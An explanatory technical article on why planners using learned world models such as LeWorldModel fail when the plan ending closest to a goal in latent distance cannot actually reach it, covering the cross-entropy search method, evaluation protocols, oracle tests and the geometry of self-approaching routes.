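# Latent shortcuts in goal-directed planning: when the plan that ends closest to the goal in a learned representation cannot reach it

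## How a planner searches for a goal in a learned representation

In robotics and machine learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts the results of actions. An agent can plan by trying out action sequences inside the model, comparing each predicted end state with a goal, and carrying out the sequence that ends nearest to it. In one widely studied family of systems, the goal is a picture, such as an image of a block in its target position. The prediction and comparison both take place in a learned representation, where a neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers and "nearest" means the smallest distance between two lists. This distance can be misleading. In a latent shortcut, the plan ends close to the goal in the representation, but a wall separates the two places in the environment.

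A large object, such as the robot's own arm, fills so many pixels that it dominates a pixel-by-pixel comparison of two pictures. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for measuring distance in a learned representation, although comparing pixels would be simpler.

### From two pictures to a plan

Much of the research on this failure uses LeWorldModel, a small world model that plans from images. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, build it from two neural networks. The *encoder* turns an image into a *latent*, a vector of 192 numbers. The *predictor* takes a latent and an action and returns an estimate of the next latent. (On some tasks it receives the last three latents rather than one.)

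Planning starts with the encoder, which computes one latent from the present image $o_0$ and another, $z_g$, from the goal image $o_g$. The planner then proposes a sequence of actions and runs the predictor along it, feeding each output back in as the next input:

$$\hat z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_0), \qquad \hat z_{k+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_k, a_k), \qquad k = 0, \dots, H-1.$$

The resulting chain of latents is a *rollout*, and its length $H$ is the *planning horizon*. Nothing moves in the environment while this goes on. At the end of the rollout the planner scores the candidate by its *terminal latent distance*, the squared Euclidean distance between the last predicted latent and the goal's latent:

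$$C(a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}) = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{192} \left(\hat z_{H,i} - z_{g,i}\right)^2.$$

If latents had only two numbers, the distance between (1, 2) and (4, 6) would be 3² + 4² = 25. Papers call this quantity the L2 cost, and it is the planner's whole objective, with no reward or map. The score depends only on the last latent, so two candidates that take different routes to the same ending get the same score, and a candidate that passes through the goal and continues gets a score for where it stops.

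What remains is to find a sequence with a low cost. A LeWorldModel plan has five predictor steps, each covering a block of five consecutive actions, so 25 actions in all. Where an action is a movement in the plane, that makes fifty numbers to choose. LeWorldModel chooses them with the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which works by repeated sampling. One pass with the usual settings goes like this:

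1. Draw 300 candidate sequences from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over action sequences. On the first pass every number in the sequence has mean zero and variance one.
2. Roll out each candidate in the predictor and compute its terminal latent distance.
3. Keep the 30 candidates with the smallest distances, known as the elites, and throw the other 270 away.
4. Reset the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the elites.

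The next pass samples from the new distribution. If most of the elites began by moving right, the mean shifts right. The variance shrinks wherever the elites agree, so later candidates bunch together. After 30 passes the planner has scored 9,000 candidates, which takes 45,000 predictor steps, and it uses the mean of the final distribution as its plan. You et al. measured about half a second for a whole search on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

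CEM uses the distance only to rank candidates, so taking the square root of every score, or multiplying them all by ten, would leave the same 30 elites. Maes and colleagues point out that the search can converge on a sequence that is not the best overall, and that it gets harder to use as the number of action dimensions grows.

A common variant, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), replaces the elites' mean with a weighted average of all the candidates, in which a candidate's weight falls exponentially as its cost rises. A planner can also follow the gradient of the cost back through the network, though this tends to do worse. On a block-pushing task with goals 25 steps away, LeWorldModel reached 96% of goals with CEM, 84% with the gradient method Adam and 26% with plain gradient descent.

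After the search, the agent executes all 25 actions in the plan, takes a new image and searches again from there. This loop of planning, acting and replanning is called model predictive control. It limits the damage from bad predictions because every new search starts from a real image. Within a single rollout, nothing corrects the predictions and errors build up from one step to the next, which is the main reason for keeping the horizon short. But when the goal is more than 25 steps away, no candidate plan can reach it, and the planner has to choose an intermediate stopping place by latent distance alone.

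### How LeWorldModel learns its representation

LeWorldModel is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), a design that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A model of this type learns by predicting the latent of a future observation instead of its pixels, which frees it from reproducing visual detail that has no bearing on what happens next. The training material for LeWorldModel consists of recorded episodes, meaning images and the actions that came between them, without rewards or any description of a task. The encoder and the predictor train together. For each recorded transition the prediction loss is

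$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ are the encoder's latents for the two images.

On its own this loss has a useless solution. If the encoder gives every image the same latent, the predictor can be right every time and the representation holds nothing. This is *collapse*, and much of the variety among JEPAs comes from different ways of preventing it. LeWorldModel adds one regulariser, SIGReg, which pushes the latents of a training batch towards an isotropic Gaussian: a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. Checking the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each one-dimensional shadow departs from a standard bell curve. A theorem of Cramér and Wold justifies the trick, since two distributions that agree in all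 their one-dimensional projections are the same distribution. The full training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),$$

with $Z$ the batch of latents and $\lambda$ a weight of about 0.1.

No term in the training objective refers to a goal or to how far one state is from another. The prediction loss compares a predicted latent with the actual latent for the same moment, one block of five actions ahead. The regulariser constrains the overall distribution of latents, so swapping the latents of two distant states within a batch would not change its value. Yet the planner measures progress by distance between latents. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) describes a mismatch in range between the model, which learned mainly short-horizon prediction, and the planner, which minimises distance over a long horizon. The point also applies beyond LeWorldModel.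 Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that a latent can support accurate prediction without organising states by which of them an agent can reach.

Three other models come up repeatedly in this research.

- **DINO-WM.** Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, avoid collapse by never training the encoder. They take image features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, train only a predictor on top, and plan with CEM and the same squared distance.
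- **PLDM** (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model). Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, train encoder and predictor together, as LeWorldModel does, but with a longer list of anti-collapse terms. Their planner uses MPPI, replans after every action, and adds up the distance to the goal over all the predicted steps instead of taking only the last.
- **JEPA-WM.** Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, use this name for the whole family of action-conditioned JEPA world models. After comparing encoders, predictors and planners they assembled a version of their own on a frozen encoder, which outperformed DINO-WM and Meta's V-JEPA-2-AC in navigation and manipulation.

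### The test tasks

Most of the experiments run on a handful of simulated tasks. LeWorldModel comes with four, for which You and colleagues list these success criteria:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Steer a dot from one room to another through the only door | Dot within 16 pixels of the goal |
| Reacher | Bring a two-joint arm into a given pose | Joint error below 0.05 radians |
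| PushT | Push a T-shaped block to a given position and angle | Pusher and block within 20 pixels, block angle within 20° |
| Cube | Pick up a cube with a robot arm and set it down elsewhere | Cube's centre within 4 cm of the goal position |

The Wall task in DINO-WM closely resembles TwoRoom. It has a dot and two rooms separated by a wall with a door.

TwoRoom looks like the easiest of these environments, since two coordinates describe everything that changes, but a wall separates its rooms. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) explains that places geometrically close across the wall may still require a long detour through the doorway. The LeWorldModel version comes with 10,000 recorded episodes, averaging 92 steps, in which a simple noisy policy heads first for the door and then for its target. PushT and Cube add the difficulty of making contact. In Cube, a gripper a few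 millimetres from the cube cannot lift it, even if the image looks very similar to one in which they touch.

### How far away is the goal?

The natural measure of how far an agent is from its goal is the *step distance*, the smallest number of environment steps that leads from one state to the other:

$$d(s, g) = \min \{\, k : \text{some sequence of } k \text{ actions leads from } s \text{ to } g \,\},$$

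with $d(s,g) = \infty$ if no sequence does. Step distance can differ in the two directions. In PushT the agent can push the block but not pull it, so nudging it forward may take a couple of steps, while bringing it back means driving round to the far side first.

Computing the step distance for every test problem is rarely practical, so testers take a start frame and a later goal frame from the same recorded episode. The number of recorded steps between the two is the *goal offset*. The goal is reachable because the recorded actions lead to it. The offset is only an upper limit on the step distance, since in 25 steps a recorded agent may have crossed the room or hardly moved. The *action budget* is the number of actions the agent may take before the attempt counts as failed. LeWorldModel's tests use an offset of 25 and a budget of 50, which leaves room for two full plans. You et al., who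 also test longer offsets, set the budget at twice the offset.

LeWorldModel's reported success rate on TwoRoom, about 87%, is for that 25-step setting. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) showed how much the rate depends on the setting by running the released weights under several protocols, with fifty episodes for each. Only the released code's setting, an offset of 25 and a budget of 50, reproduced the published figure. An early version of the LeWorldModel paper gave an offset of 100 and a budget of 150 in its appendix, but the revised paper agrees with the code. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) reports a still lower success rate on TwoRoom problems selected for distance.

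| Choice of goal on TwoRoom | Action budget | LeWorldModel's success | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps later in the recording | 50 | 87% | Maes and colleagues |
| 25 steps later in the recording | 50 | 84% | Singh |
| 100 steps later in the recording | 50 | 12% | Singh |
| 100 steps later in the recording | 150 | 14% | Singh |
| The target the recorded policy was heading for | 150 | 8% | Singh |
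| Distance-controlled set | 50 | 1.7% | *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* |

The agent reached 84% of the goals when they lay about 46 units from the start on average, but only 8% when they lay about 136 units away, even though it had three times as many actions for the farther goals. Both results come from the same fifty episodes, with the same weights and planner. As a baseline for the 84%, random actions reached 9 of the 50 goals.

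An offset of 100 also limits the test to the 6,056 of 10,000 episodes that run for the full 101 frames, the maximum recording length. In these episodes the recorded policy ran out of time, and it had reached its own target in only 91 of them, so the "goal" is usually wherever an unsuccessful policy ended up. Papers still differ on the offset. *LeWAM* (2026) tests TwoRoom with an offset of 100 and a budget of 150, citing LeWorldModel as its model.

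Smaller evaluation choices also affect success rates. When problems are selected at random, 38% of the Cube problems already meet the success criterion before the agent acts. When You and colleagues dropped such problems, their retrained LeWorldModel succeeded on 48% of Cube problems, against 68% under the original protocol, with offset 25 and budget 50 both times. On Reacher, the same model's success rate rose from 86% under the original protocol to almost 100%. The original protocol had treated a shoulder joint turned through a full circle as a different pose, and had started the arm with a velocity that a single image cannot show. Other settings changed in both comparisons, so neither difference has a single established cause. The Cube criterion can also be met without matching the goal image. *LeWAM* gives the example of an episode that counts as a success because the cube lies within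 4 cm of its goal position, although the gripper never reaches the pose shown in that image.

Closely repeating the original protocol, by contrast, gives roughly the original results. With the released weights, You and colleagues obtained 85% on TwoRoom (87% published), 83% on Reacher (86%), 69% on Cube (74%) and 89% on PushT (96%). These gaps of two to seven points are small compared with the seventy-point difference between one choice of TwoRoom goals and another. Comparing papers therefore requires knowing the offset, the budget and the rule for selecting starts and goals, even when the tasks share a name. PLDM reached 79.6% in the original two-room task of Sobal and colleagues, which uses 64 by 64 pixel images, allows 200 steps and requires the agent to end within 1.4 pixels of the goal. In LeWorldModel's version, PLDM and the other comparison methods score between 97% and 100%.

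## What a latent shortcut is

A *latent shortcut* is a candidate plan that ends close to the goal in latent distance although the environment offers no correspondingly short route. This description comes from *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li, Maeda, Ogawa and Haseyama, May 2026), whose wording covers two different problems. The paper describes the shortcut as "close in latent space but unreachable within the finite action budget", which means that the goal is too many steps away. It also describes the shortcut as "not supported by feasible finite-horizon transitions", which suggests that the imagined movement cannot happen at all.

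Either fault can occur without the other. In a *ranking shortcut*, the predictions are correct, but the distance rates a state as near the goal when it is many steps away. In a *prediction shortcut*, the model predicts movement towards the goal that the environment does not allow, such as a walk through a wall. Neither name is standard, and the literature has no settled alternatives.

### A corridor shaped like a U

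Suppose an agent moves on a grid, and the encoder maps each position to its coordinates. The latent is then two numbers that give the agent's exact position. A corridor runs from the start at (0,4) down to (0,0), across to (1,0) and up to the goal at (1,4), with a wall between the two arms. At each step the agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay still. A move into a wall leaves the agent in place. The shortest route takes 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 steps, but the squared latent distance from start to goal is only (1 − 0)² + (4 − 4)² = 1.

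| Steps walked along the route | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps still to go | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared latent distance to the goal | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A planner with a horizon of 3 compares plans by where they end after three steps. Staying put scores 1, while walking three steps along the route to the goal ends at (0,1) and scores 1² + 3² = 10. No three-step plan scores below 1, so the agent stays. Replanning does not help, because the next search starts from the same place and returns the same plan. In this ranking shortcut, every prediction is correct, but the planner chooses a plan that ends nine steps from the goal over one that ends six steps away.

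Suppose the model wrongly predicts that "right" passes through the wall, from (0,4) straight to (1,4). This error creates a prediction shortcut. The plan "right, stay, stay" gets a predicted score of 0, the lowest possible, but when the agent carries it out, it hits the wall and remains at (0,4), where the true score is 1.

The difference is easy to write down. Let $\hat z_H(a)$ be the latent that the model predicts for the end of plan $a$, and $z_H(a)$ the encoder's latent for the image the agent sees after really executing it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, split the planner's cost into a real-outcome cost and a prediction error:

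$$C(a) = C_{\text{real}}(a) + \varepsilon(a), \qquad C_{\text{real}}(a) = \lVert z_H(a) - z_g \rVert_2^2.$$

In the ranking shortcut, $\varepsilon$ is zero for both plans, but $C_{\text{real}}$ ranks them in the opposite order from the step distance. In the prediction shortcut, $\varepsilon$ is −1 for the plan through the wall, and that error alone causes the planner to choose it.

Lengthening the horizon to 9 steps removes the ranking shortcut. If the predictions are correct, the full route scores 0 and staying scores 1, so the agent takes the route. Eight steps are too few because they lead only to (1,3), which scores 1, the same as staying. But the longer horizon does not correct the faulty prediction. The plan through the wall also scores 0, and far more nine-step sequences pass through the wall than follow the one real route.

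Robot-arm tasks show a similar dependence on the horizon. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) used the real simulator to predict five steps ahead on sixteen Meta-World benchmark tasks. Success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps ahead. They scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects to the target, so a ranking failure does not require a learned representation. With a learned model and distant goals, planning succeeded 47% of the time when the rollout extended as far ahead as the goal, compared with 30% for replanning with the short rollout.

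The names researchers use don't follow this division. You et al. describe "spurious low-cost basins", regions far from the goal where the distance is nevertheless low, which correspond to the ranking shortcut. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) also attributes failures on distant TwoRoom goals to the planning objective rather than prediction. On the prediction side, *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes optimisation that concentrates on model errors too rare to matter in the training data. *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) uses "ranking blocker" for a plan that fails in the environment but scores better than every workable plan in the pool, although the cause it studies is prediction error.

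### Replacing the predictor with the simulator

An *oracle predictor* is the real simulator used in place of the learned predictor, so every imagined outcome is correct. The encoder and the distance do not change. In the corridor, the oracle removes the prediction shortcut, because "right" from (0,4) now leaves the agent in place and scores 1. The ranking shortcut remains, so with a horizon of 3 the agent still does not move.

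The agent therefore fails both before and after the swap, even though the swap corrected a real fault. If the success rate does not change under an oracle, correcting the predictions was not enough, but the original predictions may still have been wrong. Checking them requires comparing the predicted and real outcomes of the plan that the planner chose.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *IMWM*, where it is called "oracle dynamics". They replaced the learned dynamics with the simulator and kept the same encoder, cost function, number of candidates and replanning schedule. On TwoRoom, this barely changed LeWorldModel's success rate. Such a swap also changes the search, since CEM selects different elites on each pass and ends up with different candidates.

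Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, avoided that complication by keeping the candidates fixed. They took 64 action sequences from the last CEM pass in each of 144 episodes and executed every one from the episode's starting state. They then ranked the sequences twice, once by the predicted latent and once by the latent of the image the agent actually reached. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than a random pick.

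For JEPA-WM on PointMaze, where a ball has to roll to a marked place in a maze, scoring real outcomes instead of predicted ones cut the regret from 0.61 to 0.06, so prediction errors account for most of the bad choices there. On PushT the regret fell from 0.58 to 0.53, so correct predictions would leave the choice almost as poor. Both results come from a small search of five passes with 64 samples each. The same score had already selected the candidates several times, which made them similar and hard to rank. The score did better on candidates from the first pass.

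### Failures that only look like shortcuts

A planner can also fail because its search never tried a good plan. With a horizon of 9, the corridor has 5⁹ (nearly two million) action sequences, and only one reaches the goal. Nine thousand random draws would include that sequence less than 0.5% of the time. If the search misses it, the agent follows another plan, even though the right one would have ranked first by distance.

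Jia and colleagues test for this by scoring a plan that they already know to work. If the planner's own cost prefers it to every candidate in the search, they call the failure a *search failure*, and otherwise a *scoring failure*. They applied the test to short tasks whose solution fits within the horizon:

- On 64 PushT tasks, DINO-WM's planner failed 20 times. In 17 of those failures the known solution scored better than all 900 candidates that Jia and colleagues had recorded.
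- On 64 Wall tasks it failed 25 times, and in 19 of them a scripted path through the door scored better than the planner's best final candidate.

Missed candidates are common enough to affect published success rates. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed only how CEM draws its samples, keeping the same models, costs and number of rollouts. Their models read actions in blocks of five. The usual search draws all five independently, so the movements in a block partly cancel each other. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per block and held it for all five steps. Failures dropped from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes across three models on PushT, Wall and PointMaze. Better search avoided about 55% of the failures, with a lower confidence limit of 38%.

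For that percentage, Yin and colleagues count every failure that another planner could avoid as "search error", including failures caused by plans that the model overrates because they lie outside its training data. The same prediction shortcut can therefore be a search error under their definition and a scoring failure under that of Jia and colleagues.

Missed candidates and ranking shortcuts also overlap. In the corridor, plans that go part of the way round end at scores of 10 or 17, so CEM discards them and samples more plans that stay near the start. A misleading distance can therefore keep the search from ever reaching the full route. In 86 of 87 failed TwoRoom episodes in Gao and colleagues' oracle test, neither of the two recorded searches contained a candidate that reached the goal. They conclude that the search was at fault. But the latent distance had steered that search, so a ranking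 shortcut could also explain why it ended without good candidates.

Ordinary accumulated prediction error is also different from a prediction shortcut. Suppose small errors add up and the predicted end of the nine-step route drifts half a unit from the goal. The route then scores 0.25 instead of 0, which is still better than the 1 for staying, so the agent reaches the goal. If the drift exceeds one unit, the planner rejects the route and stays. An oracle would fix this failure too, so an improvement under an oracle does not by itself establish a prediction shortcut. In a prediction shortcut, the chosen plan relies on an impossible movement, whereas here the model correctly predicted the result of the chosen plan, staying, and misjudged the rejected route.

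The recordings may also be missing a short route that exists. For example, the corridor's wall might have a door at the top that no recorded episode used. The start and goal would then be one step apart, and the latent distance would be right. Someone who estimated step distance from the recordings would get nine steps and wrongly report a latent shortcut. *Predictive but Not Plannable* acknowledges this limit in its own method, which learns from recorded step counts whether a goal is within reach. The word "unsupported" can mean that a route is absent from the data or that it is impossible in the environment, which are different properties.

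### Scoring a moment that never comes

Many planners predict $H$ steps ahead but execute only the first $K$ before planning again. The terminal latent distance then measures how close the agent would be to the goal, in the latent space, at the end of a plan that it doesn't finish.

In the corridor, the agent can fail to reach the goal even when its predictions are correct and the distance measure is sound. Suppose it is at (1,3), one step below the goal, with a horizon of 3, and it replans after every action. "Up, stay, stay" and "stay, stay, up" both end at the goal and score 0. If the planner picks the second, the agent waits and replans, and it may repeat this forever. Scoring the position after the first action, the only one the agent executes from each plan, avoids the problem because "up" scores 0 and "stay" scores 1.

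Vesessook and Yang studied this mismatch in LeWorldModel-type models in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026 workshop). Measuring the distance at the end of the executed part instead of the end of the rollout repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom. Summing the distance over the predicted steps, known as a running cost, substantially repaired planning on the broader set of standard tasks.

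This complicates explanations based on the geometry of the latent space, because TwoRoom is their most common example and here a change of scoring time repaired it. When a new encoder or distance raises success in a planner that replans early, some of the gain may come from making up for bad timing. A fair test of geometry has to score the moment that the agent will reach, and keep that choice fixed while the geometry changes. Some of the existing evidence meets this standard. You and colleagues found their false basins with LeWorldModel's default planner settings, which execute all 25 actions before replanning, so the planner scored the moment that the agent reached.

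Timing also did not explain the failures in harder cases. On TwoRoom Far Door, a navigation test that Vesessook and Yang describe as deceptive, planning with the best single-number latent cost reached only 26.5% of goals, even with the timing corrected. A planner that went through waypoints and used a separate controller to move between them reached 78.8% to 92.7%. Simple retrieval of the nearest recorded example also worked well, so the results do not show that any one way of choosing waypoints is best. They suggest that distance to the final goal is a poor guide when the agent must first move away from that goal.

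The corridor behaves in the same way. If the planner uses a horizon of 9 but executes three steps and scores the position after the third, walking scores 10 and staying scores 1. The ranking shortcut returns because scoring at that point effectively cuts the horizon to 3. A running cost also favors staying, which adds up to 9 over nine steps, while the correct route adds up to 64. The route has the lower total only when the horizon exceeds 64 steps. A waypoint at (0,1) works with a horizon of 3, because the distance to it falls with every step down.

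### Scoring the whole path

A running cost takes account of the intermediate steps but still measures each one by its latent distance to the goal. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Traj-LeWM*, instead train a network to judge the whole predicted path. For a path with latents $z_0, \dots, z_T$, its cost is

$$S(\tau \mid g) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell\left(z_t,\; z_{t+1} - z_t,\; z_g - z_t,\; \eta_t\right),$$

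where $\eta_t$ marks how far along the path the step lies. The learned function $\ell$ receives the current latent, the change to the next one and the difference from the goal, and returns a non-negative number. It can give a low cost to a step that leads away from the goal, provided that good trajectories contain such steps.

The network learns from pairs in which a recorded expert trajectory should cost less than a bad one. Some bad examples are expert trajectories paired with the wrong goal, and others have noise added to their intermediate latents but not their endpoints. The rest are failed attempts by a planner that uses only the endpoint distance, which tries 200 problems in the environment after each round of training. Training on these pairs also changes the encoder, so Traj-LeWM differs from LeWorldModel in its representation as well as its cost. The finished planner adds the path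 cost to the usual endpoint distance.

Huang and colleagues tested the combinations under LeWorldModel's evaluation protocol, averaging the full method over three sets of 50 problems per task.

| Trained model | What the planner scores | PushT | Cube | Reacher | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | Endpoint | 96% | 74% | 86% | 87% |
| Traj-LeWM | Endpoint | 98% | 80% | 84% | 94% |
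| Traj-LeWM | Path | 78% | 69% | 94% | 80% |
| Traj-LeWM | Endpoint and path | 99% | 88% | 93% | 94% |

On TwoRoom, the whole gain came from training. Success rose to 94% with the endpoint distance alone, and adding the path cost did not change it. On Cube and Reacher, the path cost added eight and nine points, respectively. Training also used failures from the live environment, which LeWorldModel does not use, so the comparison with LeWorldModel does not isolate the benefit of scoring paths.

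A more direct test paired successful and failed attempts at the same problem that had nearly equal endpoint distances. The path cost ranked the successful attempt above the failed one in 83% of pairs on TwoRoom and 94% on Reacher, with PushT and Cube in between, so paths carry information that endpoints don't.

That information could help against a prediction shortcut, since a path through a wall contains a jump that no expert trajectory makes. Huang and colleagues examined pairs of candidates for which the model had predicted the endpoint badly. Adding the path cost ranked the successful candidate first more often on TwoRoom (by 5.5 percentage points), Reacher (3.8) and Cube (3.1), and slightly less often on PushT (1.0). The gains are modest, and bad endpoint predictions include ordinary errors as well as impossible movements.

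In tests on a real Franka robot arm, with goals that lay 1.5 seconds ahead in a recording, Traj-LeWM succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and LeWorldModel in 10. Traj-LeWM had two collisions and LeWorldModel had four. Twenty trials are too few to establish that Traj-LeWM is better.

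## When straight-line distance keeps candidates in the right order

CEM uses only the order of the candidates, so the planner's score only has to rank a candidate fewer steps from the goal no worse than one farther away. A distance can do this even if it is a poor estimate of the number of steps.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, use the term "decision-metric aligned" for a representation in which one plan has a lower latent cost than another exactly when its real outcome is better. They also work out how much distortion the order can survive. Suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, and the predicted endpoint is off by at most $\epsilon$. Plan $i$, with real cost $c_i$, is then certain to score better than plan $j$ if

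$$\mu\, c_j > L\, c_i + 2\epsilon.$$

With $\mu = 1$, $L = 2$ and perfect predictions, the guarantee covers only pairs in which one plan ends more than twice as far from the goal as the other. That distance is measured between simulator states and ignores walls. In the U-shaped corridor, the encoder returned exact coordinates, so it had no distortion, yet the ranking shortcut still arose. Explaining that failure requires defining the true order by step distance.

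Researchers in classical search, in which a program explores a known graph of states, also came to favour order over exact values. In *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023) trained the function that guides the search to rank states instead of estimating their remaining cost, and it did better on all eight of their test problems. One reason they give is that a strictly increasing transformation preserves a correct ranking, so more functions will work. Wilt and Ruml, in *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search*, found that the guiding function's rank correlation with the true distance helps predict when a greedy search will work.

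Accurate prediction does not determine which goal is closer in the latent space. Suppose the agent's latent is (0,0), two goals have latents (1,0) and (0,2), and the model predicts every movement correctly. If we multiply the first coordinate of every latent by three and adjust the predictor to match, every prediction is still correct. But the goals' distances change from 1 and 2 to 3 and 2, so their order reverses. A theorem in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* shows that whenever two goals lie in different directions from the agent, and those directions are not exactly opposite, two exact models can rank the goals in opposite orders.

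### Why exact agreement asks too much

Wu, Fan and Zhang (2026), in *Order-Consistent Latent Geometry for Reliable Short-Horizon Planning in World Models*, ask which geometry would keep candidates in the right order. They assume perfect predictions, so every failure they find is a ranking shortcut. They also assume that step distance is the same in both directions.

The obvious requirement is that latent distance (not squared) should equal step distance. If states A, B and C lie in that order along a shortest route, the steps from A to B and from B to C add up to the steps from A to C. The latent distances would then have to add up too, and straight-line distances do so only when B lies on the line segment between A and C. This holds for any three states on the route, so the whole route would have to be a straight line in the latent space.

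Straight-line distance cannot match step count exactly even at a junction of three corridors. Let each corridor be one step long, with ends P, Q and R. P and Q are two steps apart and each is one step from the junction, so the junction must lie halfway between them, with Q directly opposite P. By the same argument, R lies directly opposite P, which gives Q and R the same latent although they are two steps apart. *Isometric Embeddings of Finite Metric Trees into $(\mathbb{R}^n,d_{1})$ and $(\mathbb{R}^n,d_{\infty})$* (2020) notes that no network without loops that has three or more ends fits exactly into Euclidean space of any dimension.

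Training can bring straight-line distance closer to route length. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) does this by penalising every change of direction along a recorded latent path. This is stricter than ranking requires, since some bends leave the candidates in the right order. Straight paths also help planners that follow gradients, because they make the planning objective easier to optimise.

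### Routes that never seem to lead away

Wu and colleagues replace exact agreement with a weaker condition. Let $\eta(t)$ be the latent after the agent has travelled a distance $t$ along a shortest route. For any three points $s < t < r$ on the route, they require

$$\lVert \eta(t) - \eta(r) \rVert \le \lVert \eta(s) - \eta(r) \rVert .$$

As the agent advances, the latent distance to any state still ahead of it must never grow. Geometers call a curve with this property *self-approaching*. In *Self-Approaching Graphs*, Alamdari, Chan and colleagues (2013) credit the idea to Icking, Klein and Langetepe and give a simple test. At every point, the rest of the curve must stay on or ahead of the line perpendicular to the direction of travel (in higher dimensions, the perpendicular plane). In *Generalized self-approaching curves*, Aichholzer, Aurenhammer and colleagues (1998) give an equivalent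 condition, that from any point the rest of the curve fits inside a right angle with its corner at that point. A curve can be self-approaching in one direction of travel but not in the other.

The route through the U-shaped corridor is not self-approaching. Halfway down the left arm, at (0,2), the agent is moving down and the goal at (1,4) is above it, so the goal lies behind the perpendicular to the route. The route is also too long. Icking and colleagues proved that a self-approaching curve in the plane is at most 5.3332 times as long as the straight line between its ends, and this route is 9 times as long.

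The condition is stricter than necessary for a planner with one fixed goal, because it treats every later state on the route as a possible goal. It also covers points between predictions, since Wu and colleagues join successive predicted latents with straight segments so that predicting less often does not hide a reversal. But the planner scores only the predicted latents, so a reversal that begins and ends between two of them may never affect its choice.

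### What one sharp bend does

The simplest route that can fail has two straight segments. Put the turning point at the origin. The agent is at $ru$, a distance $r$ from the turn, and the goal is at $bv$, a distance $b$ beyond it. Here $u$ and $v$ are directions of length one, both pointing away from the turn. With $c = u \cdot v$, the cosine of the angle between them, the squared latent distance to the goal is

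$$F(r) = \lVert ru - bv \rVert^2 = r^2 + b^2 - 2rbc, \qquad F'(r) = 2(r - bc).$$

Moving forward reduces $r$, which lowers the score only while $r > bc$. If $c \le 0$, this holds everywhere on the segment, so the distance keeps the right order for every position of the agent and the goal. If $c > 0$, the order reverses once the agent is within $bc$ of the turn. The order is therefore right for all positions exactly when $u \cdot v \le 0$, which means that the two segments meet at a right angle or wider and the route does not double back on itself.

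Near a sharp bend, a step back can score better than a step forward. For a step of length $h$, smaller than $r$, the difference is

$$F(r+h) - F(r-h) = 4rh - 4hbc = 4h(r - bc),$$

which is negative when $r < bc$. Take an angle of 60°, so that $c = 0.5$, with $b = 1$, $r = 0.3$ and $h = 0.05$. Stepping back leads to 0.35 and scores 0.35² + 1 − 0.35 = 0.7725. Stepping forward leads to 0.25 and scores 0.25² + 1 − 0.25 = 0.8125. The planner retreats, although the step back leaves 1.35 to travel and the step forward only 1.25.

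| Distance from the turn | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance still to travel | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Score | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The retreat ends at 0.5, where the score is 0.75, the lowest before the turn. An agent that starts at 0.7 correctly moves forward, but then stops at the same place. To leave, it needs a horizon long enough to find a lower score beyond the turn. A point $x$ beyond the turn scores $(1 - x)^2$, which is below 0.75 once $x$ exceeds about 0.134, so the horizon has to be a little over 0.634, less than half the distance to the goal. In the U-shaped corridor, the horizon had to cover the entire route.

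Both corners of that corridor are right angles, and each passes the test on its own, but together they reverse the agent's direction. Checking bends one at a time can therefore miss a failure that checking the full self-approaching condition would reveal.

### How many branches can meet at one point

If several corridors meet at a junction, a shortest route may run from any one of them into any other, so every pair of outward directions has to be at least 90° apart. At most $2D$ such directions fit in $D$ dimensions, two along each axis, so a plane has room for four.

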